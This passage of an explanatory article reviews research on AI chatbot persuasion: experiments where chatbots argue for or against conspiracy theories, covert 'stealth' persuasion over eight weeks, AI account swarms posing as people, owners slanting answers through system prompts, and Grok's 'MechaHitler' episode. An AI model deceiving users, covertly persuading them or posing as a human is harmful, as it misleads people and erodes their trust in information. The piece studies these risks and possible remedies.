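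The effects of debunking also withstood correction better than those of bunking. After the bunking conversations, the researchers told participants that the chatbot might have lied, and a second chatbot rebutted its false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this left belief 5.8 points lower than at the start. In the fourth, the debunking group also had a corrective conversation, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

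These were close to ideal conditions for a correction. It came immediately, with a warning about the deception, from a chatbot that had the whole transcript. Someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get a correction like this.

An independent study suggests that people's ability to tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one depends heavily on outside feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people difficult questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an LLM that argued for either the right answer or the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one only 21% of the time. Without that feedback,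 the inaccurate chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

The chatbot was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer only if participants were already very confident in their own answer. As in the calculation, people need some knowledge of the subject to catch a falsehood, or someone else has to point it out. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people find hard, so true claims may be more persuasive than false ones more often on familiar subjects.

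The strongest advantage for truth was in what people said they would share. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. After debunking, the proportion who would share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would share one opposing it rose by 22.2 points.

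Bunking had a much smaller effect on what people would post. The proportion who would share a supportive post rose by 8.8 percentage points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. With GPT-5.2, it fell by 20.8 points. Even in conversations where the model followed its instructions, the effect of debunking on what people would post was about three times as large as that of bunking.

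Bunking and debunking had changed private beliefs by similar amounts in those conversations, so people apparently want to be surer of a conspiracy theory before promoting it than before privately giving it some credence. The researchers suggest this is because sharing falsehoods can hurt a person's reputation.

That seems inconsistent with the belief–sharing gap, in which people were willing to share headlines they would have recognized as false. But the participants here had just spent about ten minutes discussing whether a theory was true and had then rated their belief in it, which amounts to a very long accuracy prompt. They also had to compose a post, which takes more thought than pressing a share button, and for ethical reasons nobody published one. If Rand is right that people share falsehoods mainly because they forget to consider accuracy, this caution may largely disappear when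 people scroll through a feed.

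## Will AI make public information worse?

The people in these experiments had agreed to spend several minutes with a chatbot. Outside a study, anyone who wants to mislead people must first get their attention, which critics of the warnings about AI think is much harder than producing a convincing falsehood. Rand accepts more of the critics' case than his persuasion results might suggest, but he thinks the owners of popular chatbots already have people's attention.

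### The warnings

Almost anyone can now use AI to produce fake articles or deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The most familiar warning is that falsehoods might become so common or so convincing that people can no longer find out what is true. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) cites a survey in which 86% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

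Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that political actors increasingly use misinformation to create uncertainty, which can work even if the falsehoods persuade no one. People who keep hearing incompatible accounts of the same events may stop trusting any source to settle the matter, and then they no longer share a standard of truth.

The earlier calculation about trust shows how this could do harm. The listener with no prior leaning, who was 90% confident in the source, ended up about 91% sure of the claim. Suppose months of conflicting reports cut their confidence in the source to 50%. Out of 1,000 cases, they would now hear the claim in all 500 where it is true and in 250 of the 500 where it is false, so they should be only 67% sure. They now learn much less from accurate reporting, even though they haven't come to believe anything false.

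Experiments on individual beliefs can't show whether distrust has grown throughout the population. They mostly measure whether people accept a particular claim, and they compare two groups who live in the same country at the same time. A general rise in distrust would affect both groups equally, so it wouldn't show up in the difference between them.

That also makes the argument hard to test, because researchers would have to follow trust over years and separate the effect of AI from everything else that makes people distrust the news. Simon and Altay cite an analysis of more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at spotting false news but too skeptical of true news. They take this as evidence that the public isn't gullible. Ecker and colleagues see excessive skepticism as part of the problem, although the analysis doesn't show that AI caused that skepticism.

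*AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported a similar fear among experts before the 2026 US midterm elections, that voters would start to doubt real footage as well as believe fakes. Asking a chatbot may not help voters tell them apart. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular chatbots by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, between February and August 2026. Most of the chatbots could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the content themselves.

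### Quantity, quality and personalization

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Simon, Altay and Mercier answered three versions of the warning. The first was that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation. They replied that demand limits how much of it people consume. Falsehoods were already cheap to make and free to read, yet the average internet user saw very few, and a small group of highly active users consumed most of them. Because people's attention is limited, most additional fake articles would go unread.

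This argument works well for articles and posts that people have to seek out or come across, but less well for a chatbot's answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax proposal wants information and gets whatever mixture of truth and error it provides. Simon and colleagues set such errors aside, partly because they saw no clear way for honest users' mistakes to spread and do serious harm.

On quality, they pointed out that Photoshop had made convincing fakes possible for decades, and that journalists and fact-checkers struggled more with real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Because people see far more reliable content than misinformation, AI would have to boost the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content for its overall effect to favor misinformation.

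That estimate assumes that researchers can sort content into misleading and reliable. Rand's study of vaccine stories on Facebook suggests that this sorting misses a lot, because stories that fact-checkers had not flagged caused most of the harm.

The third warning was about personalization. Simon and colleagues replied that LLMs knew little about individual users, that targeted political ads had small effects, and that reaching people costs more than writing messages for them. Later experiments support their doubts about personal data. In the large British study, using it added very little to persuasion. Responding to a person's own reasons is a different kind of tailoring, and seems to matter more for conspiracy theories.

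Their paper also has a footnote about chatbots that pose as people on social media, form relationships with users and then feed them misinformation. In 2023, they considered this entirely speculative and left it out of the discussion, but it is now one of Rand's main concerns.

### Two elections

After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay concluded that the predicted effects of AI had not appeared, and that politicians' willingness to lie had mattered much more. Their main explanation is that voters are hard to persuade by any means. They cite an analysis of 40 field experiments in which campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

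But 2024 was a poor test of AI advertising, because US campaigns had barely begun to use it. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, which implies that the 2024 total was at most about $62,000 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*).

The midterms were a better test, and the critics' prediction held up well. About 90% of the AI-generated ads came from Republican-affiliated groups, and Republicans lost heavily. Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Senate race in Texas. Tadepalli (2026) adds in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If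 the ads had won over many voters late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls instead.

The ads may still have had some effect. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them, and polls can be wrong for many reasons. A small effect would be invisible in such a bad year for the party, but the results are evidence against the more dramatic predictions.

Some campaigns also used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters, which is closer to what Rand and his colleagues studied. Tadepalli reports that in one campaign, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. If everyone who replied were an opposition voter and as persuadable as the Americans in Rand's election study, where about 1 in 25 changed sides, the campaign would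 gain about seven votes per 10,000 voters targeted.

Using chatbots to persuade voters might still be good value. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared chatbots with ordinary campaigning, counting both the cost of reaching voters and the chance of persuading them. According to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, they estimated that a chatbot costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. So the difficulty of reaching people greatly reduces AI's advantage but doesn't remove it.

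A chatbot that people already use can try to persuade them without first having to reach them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied this kind of persuasion with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

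Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21. The covert chatbot presumably had few chances to argue, since most people don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't make its users debate it.

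When people do talk to a chatbot, the conversation seems to affect more than their survey answers, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behavior. Simon, who co-wrote both of the skeptical papers, now accepts that AI is persuasive and calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks the hard part, for both harmful and helpful uses, is getting people's attention. Debunking has this problem too, because a person who is sure that 9/11 was an inside job has little reason to seek out a chatbot that will argue otherwise.

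### Who already has an audience?

Rand agrees with much of this. On Scaling Laws, he said that effects on real votes would be substantially smaller than those in his experiments, which asked about hypothetical votes, and that few opponents would visit a chatbot on a candidate's website. He also doesn't expect larger models to become dramatically more persuasive soon, because a model has to be about ten times as large to gain another point or two.

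Rand differs from the critics on why misinformation survives. Simon and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the people who consume it have access to good information but reject it, which is the post-truth narrative limited to a small minority. Rand's experiments suggest that many such people would respond to good evidence if they saw it. But if people are that responsive, their resistance to persuasion protects them less than the critics suppose, and their main protection is that persuaders struggle to get their attention. Anyone who did get it could change many minds, with falsehoods as well as facts.

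AI swarms might make public information worse. A swarm is a large number of AI-run accounts that act together online while passing as separate people. Rand co-wrote an article about the danger in Science in January 2026. An operator could run thousands of convincing accounts that form relationships with people and only later begin to promote a cause. The accounts would join conversations that people were already having, so they could reach people who never visit a chatbot.

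Swarms could also mislead people about what others think. Rand described a study of conspiracy theories that only a tiny fraction of people believe. On average, the believers thought most people agreed with them. A swarm could make such a mistake look correct. Rand says he no longer treats social media as a guide to public opinion and assumes by default that an unfamiliar account isn't a real person. His distrust is close to the loss of trust that Ecker and colleagues describe, which swarms can cause without changing anyone's vote.

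There is little evidence so far that such operations persuade people. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how widely they had spread. Tadepalli also mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting Nvidia sell to China, and doubts that they changed any minds. But researchers know only about the operations that somebody detected, and the best imitations of people are the hardest to detect. Ahmed describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 stories by seven invented reporters, and legitimate outlets published some of them.

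Rand's biggest concern is the small number of companies whose chatbots people already consult. He thinks these chatbots generally give very good information now, but only as long as people such as OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, want them to. An owner could slant the answers on some issue by changing the system prompt, the operator's instructions to the chatbot, which users usually don't see. The critics' points about demand and attention don't apply to this risk, because millions of people would get slanted answers to questions they had asked for their own reasons.

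The covert persuasion experiment comes closest to testing this fear, and the result is mostly reassuring. One percentage point is a small change, though it might matter in a close contest if it applied to everyone who used a popular chatbot. An owner could also keep trying for years, and nobody knows whether the effect would accumulate. Participants already had a view on the policy in the experiment. An owner might be more persuasive on subjects that users know nothing about, where they have to rely most on their source.

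### How accurate are everyday chatbots?

Rand's favorable view of current chatbots rests partly on his own research. On Scaling Laws, he described a working paper on X users who had asked Grok or Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether a post was true. Three professional fact-checkers also judged 100 of the posts. Both chatbots agreed with the fact-checkers much more often than not, but less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. When the researchers gave the posts directly to Grok 3 and Grok 4, two of the models behind Grok, both matched the fact-checkers as closely as the fact-checkers matched one another.

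Musk had disliked Grok 3 because it kept contradicting him, and Grok 4 was supposed to be less "woke". In this sample, Grok 4 was as accurate as Grok 3 and still rated Republicans wrong more often than Democrats. An owner's attempt to change a model's politics evidently doesn't always work. But Rand's election experiments show that a simple instruction can make a chatbot campaign for either side, and in July 2025 a new system prompt led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" on X. According to Renée DiResta, who co-hosted the interview and is one of Ecker's co-authors, people's use of Grok to check facts kept growing afterward.

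The Brennan Center's tests also support Rand's view of chatbots as sources of political information, though not as judges of images. The chatbots consistently disputed election conspiracy theories, including claims about rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud.

Good answers still reach few people. The posts that users asked about had roughly a million views on average, while Grok's replies had about a hundred. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to ask Grok, while Democrats were somewhat more likely to ask Perplexity. This split matters little while both chatbots mostly agree with professional fact-checkers, but it would make it easier for a chatbot's owner to mislead one party's supporters.

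### Telling users who instructs the chatbot

Rand's main remedy is to let people find out who controls a chatbot, what is in its system prompt and, ideally, what data its developers used to train it. OpenAI, for instance, could show users the prompt and any extra training behind a chatbot that someone else had built on its models. Rand doubts that telling people they are talking to an AI helps much, which the voters in his election experiments already knew.

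Rand doesn't expect companies to reveal how they train their base models, the general-purpose models on which other chatbots run. An owner could introduce a slant during that training, so the disclosure he considers realistic would do least about what he sees as the most serious threat.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot set up to change their views. Some participants first read a short warning that LLMs may present information selectively and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate.

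The warnings cut the average change in opinion by about half. The reduction was 1.8 points out of 100 in the first experiment, on housing policy, and a little over 3 points in the second, which covered 15 topics. Trust in generative AI fell by less than a point, which was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the chatbot would take. This worked no better than the general warning. That result is awkward for Rand's proposal, because knowing the chatbot's actual instructions should be more useful than knowing that it might have some. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

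People may also give less weight to a chatbot's background when its arguments seem strong. In a debunking experiment that Rand mentioned on Scaling Laws, his team told Democrats that the chatbot had learned from Republican speeches, Fox and Breitbart, and told Republicans that it had learned from Democratic politicians, CNN and MSNBC. People rated it as more biased but changed their minds just as much. Rand thinks people consider the source mainly when they are unsure about the content. This helps chatbots debunk conspiracy theories, but it could also help them mislead people.

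The warning experiments used chatbots only to persuade, so it is unclear whether people who read the warning would also discount a chatbot used to inform them. Orchinik and Rand want future research to find warnings that help people resist manipulation but still learn from accurate answers.
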